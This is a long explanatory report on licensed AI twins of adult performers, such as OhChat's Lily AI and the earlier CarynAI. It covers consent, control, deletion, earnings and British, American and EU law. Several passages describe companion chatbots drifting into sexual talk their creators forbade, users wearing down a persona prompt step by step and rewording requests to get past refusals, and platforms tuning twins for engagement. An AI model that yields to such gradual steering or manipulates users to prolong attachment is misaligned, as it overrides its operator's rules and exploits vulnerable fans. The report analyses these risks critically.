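This could happen to a less famous performer than Price through a studio contract. Penny Barber told The Daily Beast that she had twice found a clause giving the company AI rights to her likeness. "They can have my AI rights for $2 million," she said, but she didn't expect anyone to pay that. Another interviewee said contracts contained legal jargon that an 18- or 19-year-old wouldn't understand. In every case that performers described to the outlet, the company dropped the clause when asked, but that protects only performers who notice it. The porn site Lustery has instead added a clause promising not to replace performers with AI unless they consent, according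 to 404 Media's *Homemade Porn Site Promises Not to Train AI on Performers*.

AI twins also threaten performers who never license their likeness. Reid accepted that AI might do to some of them what Uber did to taxi drivers, and she advised joining in early. That may be sensible for her, but it doesn't help performers who lose customers to her twin. Young told Polyester that AI versions of real creators were the most effective product for now because decades of reputation were hard to invent. He thought wholly artificial characters might build similar reputations in five or ten years. If he is right, twins of real people could be temporary, and today's creators are helping to build an audience for the artificial characters that will replace them.

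OhChat defends itself by pointing to its terms. Young told Kemp that creators keep 80% of what their twins earn, and Polyester also gives the company's share as 20%. It is hard to call that exploitation unless the sums are small or creators can't easily leave, in which case Drage's objection is much stronger.

### A relationship with nobody on the other side

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, objected that customers are buying "algorithmic theatre", the illusion of a reciprocal relationship. The twin writes as if it desires the customer and has missed him, but nobody actually desires or misses him. Walsh also said that platforms profit from engagement, so they tune the AI to keep people coming back, spending more time and probably more money.

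A defender can reply that OnlyFans was never very reciprocal either. A creator who sends one warm message to thousands of subscribers doesn't know most of their names. But the twin differs in scale, because a human creator gets tired or bored and needs sleep, which limits how much of a fan's time she can take up. Price and Phillips present the absence of these limits as the twin's main advantage.

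The strength of the incentive depends partly on pricing. OhChat sells monthly packages, so another hour of texting within a package uses computing power but brings in no extra money. The company profits when a customer renews or moves up to a more expensive package, and attachment would encourage both. Candy AI charges for each picture or video, which gives it a more direct reason to prolong a conversation.

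Reid unintentionally gave Walsh's argument some support. She wanted her twin to stay friendly with users who opposed trans rights, which she supports, and worried about how it could disagree without driving them away. She thought users wouldn't want to engage if it ended the conversation, as some other chatbots did, so she wanted it to steer them towards sport or another subject. Her motive was at least partly kindness, but she was designing the twin to keep talking even in circumstances where, she acknowledged, a person would walk out of the room.

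Sandra Wachter, professor of technology and regulation at the University of Oxford, doubted whether it was "socially beneficial" to reward and make money from "human-computer interaction masquerading as emotional discourse". The consent of performer and fan doesn't answer her objection, which concerns the effect on everyone else when companies have a reason to make such products common. Bourbeau similarly worries that people who can have a partner who is available at any hour and accepts every scenario will lose patience with the compromises a real partner requires.

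### When the twin says the wrong thing

Éamon Chawke, a partner at the intellectual property firm Briffa, was more concerned about the people the twins imitate. He expects a public figure's reputation to suffer if someone hacks their twin, or if the twin "hallucinates" (makes something up) and says something offensive. He added that vulnerable fans might become addicted to avatars of their heroes, which he also considered a danger to the heroes' reputations.

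Licensing may make this worse. A performer can disown a stranger's chatbot, but it is harder to disown one that she has approved and advertised, and that is sold on how closely it resembles her. Price told CNN that Jordan is "literally me", so she would find it awkward to explain that Jordan's opinions are not hers. Inventing a dog is harmless, but the same kind of error could produce a slur or a false story about a former partner. In 2023, CarynAI, a twin of the influencer Caryn Marjorie, drifted into explicit talk that Marjorie said she had never intended.

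Even a twin that makes no mistakes might hurt a creator's business, because subscribers who know she has a convincing double may begin to wonder whether she is the one answering on her real page. May, a creator interviewed by SmartCompany, said companies approached her "all the time" wanting to build a chatbot of her that subscribers could have a relationship with. She saw this as a threat to trust and authenticity.

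An explicit or tasteless message from the twin would probably embarrass Phillips less than it would most people, given what she is famous for. A twin that claimed to be human would damage her more, because she has said for over a year that fans will know the difference.

### What the two sides disagree about

People can agree about what AI twins do and still disagree about whether society should encourage them, so more information won't completely settle Wachter's question, though much of the rest of the dispute is about facts.

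Drage and the defenders disagree about what the performer keeps. What she keeps depends on whether she can change or delete her twin in practice, how much it earns her, and whether that money adds to her other income or replaces it.

The two sides also make different assumptions about a performer's legal protection. Reid's argument is most persuasive where a performer has no other remedy against people who copy her. If deepfake law lets her get copies removed quickly, she has less need to license an AI twin in self-defence. Critics would have less reason to fear AI-rights clauses if the law required a performer's consent to be specific and let her withdraw it.

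The last dispute is over how the twin affects fans. Phillips assumes they understand what they are paying for, while Walsh expects it to influence them even if they do. Studies of companion chatbot users can help show how often people become lonelier, more dependent or poorer, and how often they simply enjoy themselves.

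## Whether the performer keeps control and gains income

The closest precedent for Lily AI is CarynAI, an AI twin of the influencer Caryn Marjorie that went on sale in May 2023, when Marjorie had 1.8 million followers on Snapchat. The twin brought in about $70,000 in its first week. Marjorie closed it roughly eight months later because she felt she no longer controlled it.

### What happened to CarynAI

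A start-up called Forever Voices built CarynAI. According to Fortune's *A 23-year-old Snapchat influencer used OpenAI’s technology to create an A.I. version* (2023), the company's developers analysed 2,000 hours of Marjorie's YouTube videos to reproduce her speech and personality, and used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the language model. Fans talked to the twin on Telegram for $1 a minute, and it brought in $71,610 in a week of invitation-only testing. At that price, fans bought almost 1,200 hours of conversation, more than Marjorie could have sold of her own time, since a week has only 168 hours.

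The reported revenue comes from an income statement that Marjorie's business manager showed Fortune. It is not profit, and Fortune doesn't say how Marjorie and Forever Voices divided it.

Marjorie told Fortune that her AI twin, CarynAI, did not engage with sexual advances. When Fortune's reporter tested it, the twin didn't start the sexual talk, but it described a sexual encounter in detail after she mentioned taking off their clothes. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, reports that CarynAI later began prompting sexual conversations. Marjorie read the chat logs and found many of them too frightening to talk about.

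Police then arrested the chief executive of Forever Voices for attempted arson, which interrupted access to Marjorie's twin. CCStartup lists the streamer Amouranth and the porn performers Brandi Love, Tasha Reign and Rachel Starr among those who also had twins with the company.

Marjorie then sold the rights to use her twin to BanterAI, a start-up offering AI phone calls with influencers. BanterAI made the twin funnier, and more friendly than romantic, but users still became sexually aggressive. Marjorie said the twin's replies disturbed her more than anything the users wrote, because the twin would go along with "a really dark fantasy". She ended this version in early 2024. Meanwhile, Forever Voices had kept running its own version, which The Conversation calls "rogue".

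She therefore lost control in two ways. The software produced statements she hadn't wanted, and a company kept selling a copy of her after she had moved to another company.

### Why a written personality gives way

A prompt for a twin like CarynAI might read, "You are Caryn. You are warm and flirtatious. You do not discuss sex." The model predicts a reply that fits the prompt and the conversation so far.

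At the start, the model has little to go on besides the prompt. After an hour, the prompt's 500-word description may be followed by 10,000 words of increasingly sexual conversation, and a polite refusal is no longer the most natural continuation. A user who moves in small steps never has to ask for anything very different from what the twin has just said. The prompt may even make this easier, since it probably also tells the twin to be affectionate and keep the user company.

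CarynAI's history fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. BanterAI changed the personality, and users still drew it into the same kind of talk. But neither Fortune nor The Conversation describes the prompts, and the rules in them may have been weak or missing. Forever Voices also charged $1 a minute, so it had little financial reason to cut a conversation short.

Developers have since trained models to give a company's instructions priority over a user's, so a 2026 model may stay in character better than GPT-4 did. But The Grid describes OhChat's models as "uncensored", and a model trained not to refuse sexual requests may also be worse at refusing the few a creator has forbidden. A separate filter is usually a stronger safeguard, because it checks each request and reply against fixed rules and has no character to maintain. It can still miss a gradual change over the conversation if it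 checks only one message at a time.

Lily AI is meant for sexual talk, so Phillips's problem would differ from Marjorie's. The chatbot might play out a scenario Phillips would never agree to, or invent a story about someone she knows. Katie Price, who chose a less explicit AI, is closer to Marjorie's position.

One of CarynAI's limits did hold in Fortune's test. When the reporter asked about Marjorie's family and birthday, the twin replied that it had no "factual biography". Software can't reveal a fact that nobody gave it, although it may make one up. Creators could protect their families in the same way by leaving them out of their answers to OhChat's 50 onboarding questions.

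### What OhChat promises its creators

Marjorie said in 2023 that CarynAI was "an extension of me" and would never replace her. Phillips describes her twin in almost the same words, according to IBTimes UK. But OhChat has made more specific promises than Forever Voices is known to have made. The main ones, as Young described them to Kemp, are the signed agreement on the twin's behaviour and the creator's right to delete the twin at any time.

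If OhChat keeps these promises, Phillips has a way out that Marjorie lacked at Forever Voices, but there is little evidence that it does. Kemp relies on Young for the terms. LLMBase, summarising Wired, says creators may delete their twins at any time but that it is unclear how anyone would enforce this. Neither quotes the agreement or describes a creator who has tried to leave.

Creators on OhChat describe their control differently. In an announcement carried by Yardbarker, Price said she had wanted to be involved in every step, from the twin's styling to its tone of voice. Shauna Sand, the former Playboy model, told GamesBeat, "I don't really have control," but added that she was happy with this if she benefited. Her use of the present tense suggests that she meant the twin, although the quote comes right after her story about a magazine shoot. She also didn't mind the twin saying things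 she hadn't said.

Both accounts could be accurate, because a creator can approve her twin's hair and voice without knowing what it will write to a fan. Marjorie learned what hers was writing by reading the logs. Kemp, GamesBeat and LLMBase don't report whether OhChat's creators can read their twins' logs, and a creator who can't will have trouble telling whether the company is following her rules.

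OhChat also wants exclusivity. Its chief operating officer, Felix Henderson, told GamesBeat that the actress Carmen Electra licenses her likeness only to his company, which can then offer "the one" AI version of her. Exclusivity makes the twin easier to sell, but it weakens her position if she becomes unhappy with the terms. LLMBase names My.Club, Joi AI and SinfulX as competitors, but a creator who has signed exclusively with OhChat can't accept their offers. Deleting the twin helps her much less if the exclusivity lasts longer than the twin. It is unclear whether Phillips accepted a similar condition.

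### What deletion would have to cover

OhChat can take Phillips's twin off its site quickly, but removing everything made from her likeness is harder because the twin consists of many files, some of which are on other people's devices. OhChat hasn't described its deletion process in its interviews, so the table below is based on how such systems usually work.

| Material | Who holds it | Can OhChat erase it? |
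|---|---|---|
| The creator's photographs, voice recordings and sample texts | OhChat | Yes, though backups may last longer |
| Files trained to reproduce her face and voice | OhChat | Yes |
| Fans' conversations with the twin | OhChat | Yes, if the agreement or the law requires it |
| Shared models trained on those conversations | OhChat, and any company it supplies | Not without retraining or replacing them |
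| Pictures, videos and voice notes that fans have saved | Fans | No |

The trained files matter most, because anyone who has them can produce new pictures and speech. If OhChat deleted the original photographs but kept these files, it could rebuild the twin in minutes.

Other character services' terms suggest what exceptions a company might want. Storychat lets users publish characters for other people to talk to. Its terms allow it to keep a "de-identified snapshot" of a deleted public character so that other users' chats don't break, and to retain copies for backups, security and legal reasons. That may be reasonable for an invented character, but it makes little sense for a twin of Phillips, who would still be recognisable in anything worth keeping. Terms.Law, a site that reviews online contracts, warns that popular characters on Character.AI can also remain after their creators delete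 their accounts.

OhChat would have a commercial reason to want such an exception. When Replika removed sexual conversation from its companion chatbots, users protested until the company restored it (Easterbrook-Smith, 2025, *Pornographic aura, AI and the value of authenticity*). Subscribers who had spent months talking to a twin might be just as angry if it suddenly disappeared.

A contract could settle much of this by listing the material. Metaphysic, which stores digital likenesses, separates recordings a customer submits, recordings the customer owns from other productions, and raw data Metaphysic captures itself. An agreement for an AI twin could use similar categories, add the trained files, and set a deadline for erasing each. No contract can recover a video a fan has saved, so "delete at any time" can only mean that OhChat stops selling the twin and making new material.

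### If OhChat fails or changes hands

CarynAI passed from one start-up to another within months, and the first kept a copy. Oh, the company behind OhChat, is also young and fairly small, with $4.5 million from its first funding round. If it ran out of money, its creditors would want to sell what they could, and a buyer might be interested in the trained twins, the creators' contracts and the conversation logs. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a policy analysis of romantic AI platforms, describes how such companies collect intimate data that they can combine into profiles of their users.

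A creator's safest protection would be a clause that automatically ends the licence if the company becomes insolvent or changes owner, and requires the company to delete the trained files first. Young's promise to delete on request helps only while someone at the company is there to do it.

Oh's crypto plans make ownership harder to follow. CryptoSlate reported in January 2025 that the company intended to sell shares in its AI characters as digital tokens. On Product Hunt, Oh's maker uses the name "superModels" for both twins and invented characters, but describes only the invented ones as things users can own and trade. The Grid doesn't make that distinction and says token holders can trade superModels. The narrower description is more likely to be right, since it comes from the company and selling stakes in a real woman's twin would need her agreement. A creator would still benefit from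 having that limit in writing.

### Studio contracts that claim AI rights

Phillips went to OhChat to get a twin, so she at least knew what she was licensing. Performers who work for studios may give away the same rights without noticing. In a Daily Beast article about the situation in late 2023, sixteen performers said they had found contract clauses allowing a company to create AI content from their likeness. The article named Brazzers, Naughty America and Letsdoeit among the studios that had used such clauses, and reported that the companies had introduced them without warning.

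The performer Alison Rey explained how someone could miss such a clause. She said that people in her industry normally sign the contract "so you can get your money and go home", and that most don't have a lawyer to call. A studio also needs less from a performer than OhChat does, because it may already own hours of footage of her and can get the permission it lacks through the clause.

Vic Lagina, a former Brazzers director, thought AI pornography could be easier and cheaper for companies than filming, and would spare them worries about consent on set. But if the performer agreed to the AI version only by signing a contract she hadn't read, it would still be doubtful whether she had consented to its terms.

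The studios dropped the clause when asked, which suggests that they didn't consider it essential, at least in 2023. But we can't tell from the sixteen people who spotted the clause how many others signed it. Lustery reverses the default with a clause against replacing performers without their consent, which protects a performer even if she never reads it. According to 404 Media, Hollywood writers' and actors' agreements with studios inspired the change. The protection would be weak, though, if a performer could consent by ticking a box in the same contract.

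### What an 80% share is worth

Henderson described to GamesBeat the same 80/20 split that Young described to Kemp. At $9.99 a month, the creator's 80% is $7.99 per subscriber, so 1,000 subscribers would bring in about $7,990 a month before tax and other costs. The 10,000 men in Phillips's slogan would bring her about $79,900 if each paid once. These sums are only illustrative, because both executives were speaking in 2025 about other creators and Phillips's terms are not known.

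The creator's share also depends on what OhChat means by revenue. If payment companies took 10% before the split, she would get $7.19 rather than $7.99. She may also owe a manager part of that. If one subscription covers several twins, OhChat has to divide the fee among their creators, perhaps by how long a fan spends with each twin.

An 80% share matches what creators keep on OnlyFans. Oh has also promised, on Product Hunt, 80% of the income to people who own its invented characters. A famous performer who brings her own audience and reputation would get the same percentage as the owner of an invented character, unless she negotiated something better.

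Headlines collected in Ground News' *Katie Price trademarks AI version of iconic alter ego in six-figure deal* describe Price's deal as a "huge six-figure deal". If that means at least $100,000, and all of it comes from her 80% share, she would need at least about 1,040 subscribers paying $9.99 a month for a year. If it is an advance, she gets the money even if few people subscribe. The tabloid account is doubtful on details, since it calls OhChat an American firm, and Kemp mentions only the percentage.

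Young also said in June 2025 that some creators were already earning "thousands of dollars per month". This is plausible for the better-known ones, since at OhChat's prices then, $2,000 a month required about 500 subscribers on the cheapest plan or 84 on the most expensive. But OhChat had only 20 creators at the time, including Electra, and Young didn't say how many he meant or what the rest earned.

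The company's later totals suggest a lower income for an ordinary creator. By March 2026 OhChat had about 1,600 users for every signed creator. If one in twenty paid $9.99 a month, the average creator would have 80 subscribers and receive about $640 a month. The one-in-twenty figure is a guess, and the average probably combines a few large incomes with many small ones.

CarynAI's first week is a poor guide to what Lily AI might earn, because it benefited from novelty and the pricing was different. Marjorie hoped for $5 million a month from 20,000 regular users. That is $250 each, or a little over eight minutes a day at $1 a minute. The same 20,000 people paying OhChat $9.99 would bring in about $200,000. Neither Fortune nor The Conversation reports that CarynAI came near Marjorie's forecast.

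### New money or the same money

A twin adds less to a creator's income than it earns if some of its subscribers would otherwise have paid her directly. OnlyFans and OhChat each keep 20%, so a fan who cancels a $9.99 subscription to her page and spends the same amount on her twin earns her no more than before.

The loss is larger if that fan was also buying messages and videos. Suppose that a fraction d of the twin's subscribers stop paying for her page, where they had been spending an average of S dollars a month. Her monthly gain per twin subscriber is then:

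0.8 × (9.99 − d × S)

The twin leaves her worse off once d is greater than 9.99/S. Here d is the share of the twin's subscribers who leave her page, and S is the amount each of them had been spending there per month. The threshold is about a third of the twin's subscribers if S is $30, and about a tenth if S is $100.

If the twin had 1,000 subscribers, 200 of whom had switched from spending $30 a month each on her page, she would still gain about $3,200 a month. If those 200 had each been spending $100, she would lose about $8,000 a month. A twin with many subscribers could therefore still reduce her income by attracting a few of her best customers. They might switch because they pay a lot for private messages, and a similar kind of attention is available for less from the twin.

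*AI Commoditizes OnlyFans Creator Attention*, from the private-company research firm Sacra, argues roughly that personal replies are valuable because a creator's time is scarce, and that software that can imitate her face, voice and way of chatting removes the scarcity. A creator who licenses a twin may be lowering the price of her own attention. But if competitors would lower it anyway, she is better off collecting some of the new income herself.

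No study has compared creators' total income before and after they launched a twin. Sand and Young both talk about the money a twin makes while the creator does nothing, but not about how it might affect her other sales. Phillips could lose less than most creators because she also makes money from videos and publicity, but she could lose more if her biggest spenders prefer the twin.

### Competition from people who don't exist

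Cherie DeVille warned that the makers of AI could take "the lion's share" of the money in sex work. Under an 80/20 split, they don't get most of the money, at least from the twin itself. Her warning applies better to wholly invented models, whose operators have no performer to pay.

Fanvue, a rival of OnlyFans, allows AI models as long as sellers disclose that the models are AI and don't copy a real person without consent. Sacra's *Fanvue as Synthetic Creator Marketplace* cites Fanvue's own estimate that AI models made up about 15% of the site's sales by value by mid-2025. Their share of the wider market is probably smaller, because Fanvue welcomes them. Fansly, where Phillips said she would publish the footage of her 1,113 event, barred photorealistic AI content in June 2025.

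The 15% also doesn't show that human creators lost sales. Fanvue's annualised revenue rose from $40 million at the end of 2024 to $65 million in April 2025, according to Sacra, so human creators could have been selling more even as AI models took a share. Some of the AI models' customers may never have paid a human creator.

SinfulX builds new characters from images that performers have licensed, without reproducing any one woman, and has signed the adult actress Georgia Koneva, LLMBase reports. This compromise gives a performer some income from invented models, but a character's popularity doesn't make her better known, and fans have no particular reason to want her involved in the next one.

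Invented characters can attract attention quickly, though Young thought they might need five or ten years to build reputations like those of real creators. Torpey (2026), in *AI Comedians Are Stealing Jokes on Instagram to Sell OnlyFans Subscriptions*, describes "Tiffany Sloane", an AI comedian that gained 360,000 Instagram followers in three weeks. Human comedians say that accounts like this one copy their routines. Sloane's profile linked to an OnlyFans page that appeared to belong to a real woman, so the invented persona may have been bringing customers to a human creator. Gaining followers this way costs nothing, and it is unclear how many of them paid for anything.

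### How much fans will pay for a real person

Easterbrook-Smith, who studies sex work at Massey University, argues that generative AI is unlikely to seriously disrupt pornography because viewers value authenticity. Viewers enjoy judging whether the pleasure in a filmed scene is genuine, which they can't do with an AI image because it doesn't record something real people did. Easterbrook-Smith expects AI to hurt standardised studio scenes most and direct sales from performers to fans least, which would be good news for most OnlyFans creators.

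The article places AI images of real performers between filmed pornography and invented models. Fans can compare a twin with the woman's real videos and posts, which makes it more interesting than an invented model. This supports OhChat's decision to sell twins of known people. It also implies that the twin's appeal depends on the real material, so a creator may not be able to stop making new videos and posts and rely on the twin. Lana Rhoades will be a useful test, since her old videos are still popular but she isn't making new ones.

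Most of this is theory rather than measurement. Easterbrook-Smith does cite a 2024 experiment by Marini and colleagues in which people reported less arousal from images they believed were AI-generated than from images they believed were real. That is evidence against a common assumption that only the picture matters. But the participants rated images and didn't choose what to buy, and customers can choose a cheaper product even if they like it slightly less.

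The article also excludes chatbots, which are central to what OhChat sells. Easterbrook-Smith mentions them only briefly, citing reviews from 2023 and early 2024 that complained of unnatural conversation and invented biographical details. Better language models have probably weakened that objection. Conversation may also depend less on authenticity than film does, because, as Domus points out, people can respond strongly to characters they know are fictional.

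Human performers may lose income even if fans prefer them. nss magazine describes an audience looking for content that seems more real, but it also quotes The Economist's observation in January 2026 that online sex work had become harder even where fans want to interact with a person. Fans have to find a creator before they can prefer her, and she now competes for their attention with accounts that can post all day. This favours Phillips, who was already famous when she launched her twin, over a new performer trying to build an audience.

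## What the law requires on consent, age and disclosure

In England and Wales it is a crime to make a realistic sexual image of an adult without her consent. Making one with her consent is generally legal, but Phillips's agreement covers only her own likeness. OhChat also has to keep children from seeing its pictures, stop customers from putting other people into them and, in some places, tell customers that they are talking to software.

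### The British offences

The main image offences are in the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which Parliament has expanded several times since 2023.

| Conduct | Maximum prison sentence | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing an intimate image, real or fake, without consent | Six months, or two years if the aim was sexual gratification or distress | 31 January 2024 |
| Creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent | Six months | 6 February 2026 |
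| Making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images | Three years | 29 June 2026 |
| Making, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images | Five years | Not in force by August 2026 |

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced the offences of creating a "purported intimate image" and requesting one. A man commits the creating offence if he intentionally makes such an image of a woman who does not consent, and he does not reasonably believe that she does. The image has to look like a photograph or film and appear to show her in an intimate state. The offence does not cover text or cloned voices, however explicit, so a hobbyist whose chatbot imitates Riley Reid only in writing would not commit it.

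Asking for such an image is a separate offence, whether or not anyone makes it and wherever the maker is. Prosecutors have up to three years to bring a case, but must do so within six months of having enough evidence. That helps performers, who may not find a fake until long after someone made it.

Phillips can give general consent instead of approving each picture, but it covers only what she agreed to. If a fan gets round OhChat's filters and produces a scene she has ruled out, he might argue that he reasonably believed she allowed it because it came from her official twin. A court would consider all the circumstances, including anything he did to find out whether she consented. His case would be weak if he had reworded his request five times to get past a refusal.

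### Why a licensed service needs a defence

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 made it an offence to make or supply a generator, which covers any program or service supplied for creating purported intimate images of a person. Ministers aimed the offence at "nudification" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, but the definition is much broader and has no exception for people who have agreed. OhChat appears to fall within it because it sells software-generated sexual pictures of Phillips.

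Under the same section, a company such as OhChat has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using its service to make such images without consent. Directors and managers who consented to the offence or connived in it are also guilty, and a British company can be liable for what it does abroad.

Prosecutors have little reason to charge a company over pictures that a performer agreed to sell. But the offence came into force only four months before Lily AI's launch, so courts have had little time to decide which steps are reasonable. OhChat would find the defence fairly easy if its software could show only women who had signed agreements, but photo uploads make it much harder.

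### When a fan uploads a photograph

Lenta.ru reported that fans can upload photos. If a fan uploads a photo of himself, there is no consent problem, because both people in the video have agreed to it.

Suppose instead that the fan uploads a photograph of a colleague, who has not consented to the video, although Phillips has. He has probably committed an offence by requesting it, and perhaps another by creating it, if a court decides that the person who instructs the software is the creator. If he never asked the colleague, he would find it hard to claim that he believed the colleague consented. If he then posts the video, he may also commit the sharing offence, because the 2003 Act covers film that "appears to show" someone. He would have a better defence if the colleague appeared only as a clothed bystander, because the image has to show the victim in an intimate state.

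OhChat would then have to prove that it took all reasonable steps, which the Act does not list. The obvious one is to require a live selfie and compare it with the uploaded photograph before generating anything. That would stop most people from using someone else's picture, although a determined user might fool the check with a deepfake. OhChat could also limit each account to one face. A checkbox for the fan to confirm that the picture is of him would be cheaper, but it would prove very little.

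It is unclear whether OhChat checks uploads. Young described policing conversations for content involving minors and non-consent, but a message filter cannot identify whose face is in a photograph.

Consent is irrelevant if the photograph shows a child. The British government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* confirms that generating or possessing child sexual abuse material is already illegal, including when AI produces it. The law treats anyone under 18 as a child. A selfie check could correctly confirm that a 17-year-old had uploaded his own picture, and the resulting video could still be illegal, so OhChat has to check age as well as identity.

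The 2026 Act's separate offence for generators of child abuse images covers only things that someone makes or adapts for that use, so a general service with poor filters might fall outside it. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, ministers must report to Parliament within 12 months of its passage, so by late April 2027, on how platforms verify the age and consent of people who appear in pornography. Ministers can then make regulations, which could make upload checks compulsory.

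### Age checks for pictures and for text

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that publish pornography to use "highly effective" age checks, such as comparing a selfie with an identity document or estimating a visitor's age from their face. Asking visitors to confirm that they are over 18 does not count. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has applied this duty to sites that publish their own pornography since January 2025 and to sites where users post it since July 2025.

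The duty to check ages covers pictures and videos that a site's software generates. Ofcom fined the operator of a nudification site £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to check ages. Lily AI's operator must therefore check the ages of British visitors to its explicit pictures, videos and calls.

The age-check duty excludes pornography that consists only of words. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the wider Act does not cover a chatbot if its users interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it does not generate pornographic content. A chatbot that sends only erotic text could probably operate in Britain without checking ages under the Act. OhChat can't rely on this for its whole service, but it might be able to offer a text-only plan without a check.

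Ministers can close this gap. The 2026 Act lets them extend the Online Safety Act to AI services, but only to deal with illegal content and the most serious offences. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, passed on the same day, lets them restrict children's access to particular online services or features. According to Osborne Clarke, the government's consultation on children's wellbeing online covered minimum ages and time limits for AI chatbots.

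In the United States, where most OhChat users were in 2025, age-check rules vary by state. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-check law for pornography sites in June 2025, and many other states have similar laws. These laws typically apply to sites where at least a third of the material is sexual, which should include OhChat.

### American law on deepfakes

The main US federal law on sexual deepfakes is the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal system, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirements.

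The Act defines consent as a voluntary authorisation free from force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion. A licensed twin should meet that test if the performer understood what she signed. Unlike the British law, the Act does not punish someone who makes a deepfake of an adult but does not share it.

It also fits performers awkwardly. For adults, the crime applies only if the person depicted had not voluntarily exposed "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting. That exception makes sense for a real scene that a performer has already sold, but it is less clear whether it covers a fake one. A defendant could argue that she has often shown her body on camera, and she could reply that she never performed the scene. Her reading seems better, because otherwise the people most often copied would have the least protection.

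Klein (2026) reports in MIT Technology Review that Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, warned that people could file removal requests against legal pornography, falsely claiming it was made without consent. The Santa Clara law professor Eric Goldman thought the Act allowed a coordinated effort to "scrub adult content from the internet". A licensed twin is an easy target for such requests because its videos are AI-made and a moderator can't tell from them that Phillips agreed.

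On 29 June 2026, Britain introduced its own 48-hour removal duty for search engines and services where users share content. The duty also covers copies that the service identifies as substantially the same. A service can refuse a request if it considers that the image is not an illegal intimate image, or that the person complaining is neither the subject nor acting for her. That should make false complaints easier to reject, although a cautious company may still prefer to delete the image.

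### If someone copies the twin or exceeds the licence

Phillips's simplest claim against OhChat would be under their contract. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so it would not help her against a fan who resold her videos or a stranger who built a second twin from them.

English law gives Phillips no general right to control her likeness. She could sue for passing off if a seller falsely implied that she had endorsed a product, or for copyright infringement if the seller used photographs whose copyright she owned. Images of her face and recordings of her voice are also personal data. If OhChat relies on her consent to process them, data protection law lets her withdraw that consent and ask for erasure. If OhChat relies on its contract with her instead, her right to erasure is weaker while the contract lasts.

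A criminal conviction may eventually help with erasure too, because the 2026 Act creates "image deletion orders", which require offenders to destroy intimate photographs and film. These orders were not in force by August, and they would probably not cover files trained to reproduce a woman's face.

Many American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people sue over commercial use of their name or likeness. Since January 2025, California has also restricted contract clauses that let a company use a digital replica in place of work the performer would have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it both lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses and was agreed without a lawyer or union negotiating for the performer. This could invalidate many of the studio clauses that performers described to The Daily Beast, but it would probably not affect a detailed agreement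 with OhChat.

Older contracts may be a bigger problem. Corey Silverstein, a lawyer for the adult industry, told Klein that some of these contracts let publishers use scenes with technology that did not yet exist. Performers who signed them might have expected a move from VHS to DVD, but not software that could generate new scenes.

Congress has considered the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would create a national right over digital replicas. In May 2026, Klein still described the Take It Down Act as the only federal law on deepfakes.

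### Telling customers that the twin is software

Britain has no general rule that a chatbot must identify itself as one. But its consumer law forbids companies from misleading people into buying things, so OhChat would risk breaking that law if the twin persuaded a fan to upgrade by claiming to be the real Phillips.

New York has the strictest relevant rule. Since November 2025, operators of AI companions have had to tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, and again at least every three hours if it continues. The law covers software that simulates a sustained relationship by remembering users, asking about their feelings and keeping up a personal conversation, which probably includes a twin that remembers its customers.

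So in New York, OhChat must now remind users overtly, which Young prefers not to do. But according to Shauna Sand, chats with a twin end well before three hours, so most customers would see only the first notice.

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. It requires reminders every three hours only for users the operator knows are minors. People harmed by a violation can sue.

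The European Union's AI Act, like California's law, requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date. A subscriber who has just bought something called "Lily AI" presumably knows it is an AI, so OhChat could argue that no further notice is needed. The argument is weaker for a live video call, where the face and voice are meant to seem real.

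The AI Act also requires companies to mark generated pictures, audio and video in a form that other software can detect, although the European Commission proposed in 2025 to give existing systems more time. If the marks survive editing, they could help a performer trace a leaked video to the service that made it. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to share harmful sexual deepfakes without the consent of the person shown.

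### Performers copied without permission

Scammers now often use fake versions of creators to steal money from their fans. In October 2026 the OnlyFans creator CeCe Rose said her team had found 371 fake accounts in one day, according to IBTimes UK's *OnlyFans Star Claims She's the 'Most Catfished Woman on the Internet'* (2026). The count is her own and may include accounts that used stolen photographs rather than AI.

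Some of these fans then blame the real woman. According to Malwarebytes' *Scammers target OnlyFans users with deepfakes* (2026), Jessieanna Campbell told USA Today that she regularly hears from men asking why she took their money and blocked them. Angry fans went to another creator's home, and she is now sometimes afraid to go out. The headline of Puri's *OnlyFans Stars Warn AI Deepfakes Are Luring Fans to Their Homes* (2026) quotes a creator as saying "I Could Be Hurt or Killed".

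A man who had sent $20,000 to a scammer using a deepfake of the performer Tanya Tate met her in a chat on a sexting app, Klein reports. He asked whether she knew him, and his eyes watered when she said no. Other men who had lost money posted false statements about Tate online. When she reported one harasser, the police told her that he was exercising his freedom of speech.

Other performers find videos of themselves with someone else's face on their body. In 2023, a psychotherapist whom Klein calls Jennifer ran her new professional photograph through a facial recognition program to see if it would find pornography she had made in her early twenties. It also found one of her old videos with another woman's face on it. Jennifer recognised the video by its garish background. She said it felt terrible to be part of somebody else's abuse.

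The law usually treats the woman whose face appears as the victim. Goldman told Klein that American privacy claims are difficult when nothing identifies the body, and editors can remove a tattoo or birthmark in seconds. The British creating offence might cover Jennifer in principle, because it includes images that are partly real film of a person, but the image must still appear to show her. Copyright is often more useful. Takedown Piracy, a company that finds stolen videos, makes digital fingerprints that still match after someone has changed the face. It has fingerprinted more than half a billion videos and had 130 million copyrighted ones removed from Google, though it does not know how many were face swaps.

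This remedy is becoming less useful as image generators improve. 404 Media's *AI influencers are deepfaking their faces onto real women's bodies* described how thieves in 2024 were still pasting AI-generated faces onto stolen footage of lesser-known creators. A newer generator can produce the whole body. It has probably learned from many performers' videos without recognisably copying any one of them, so none of those women would have an obvious claim.

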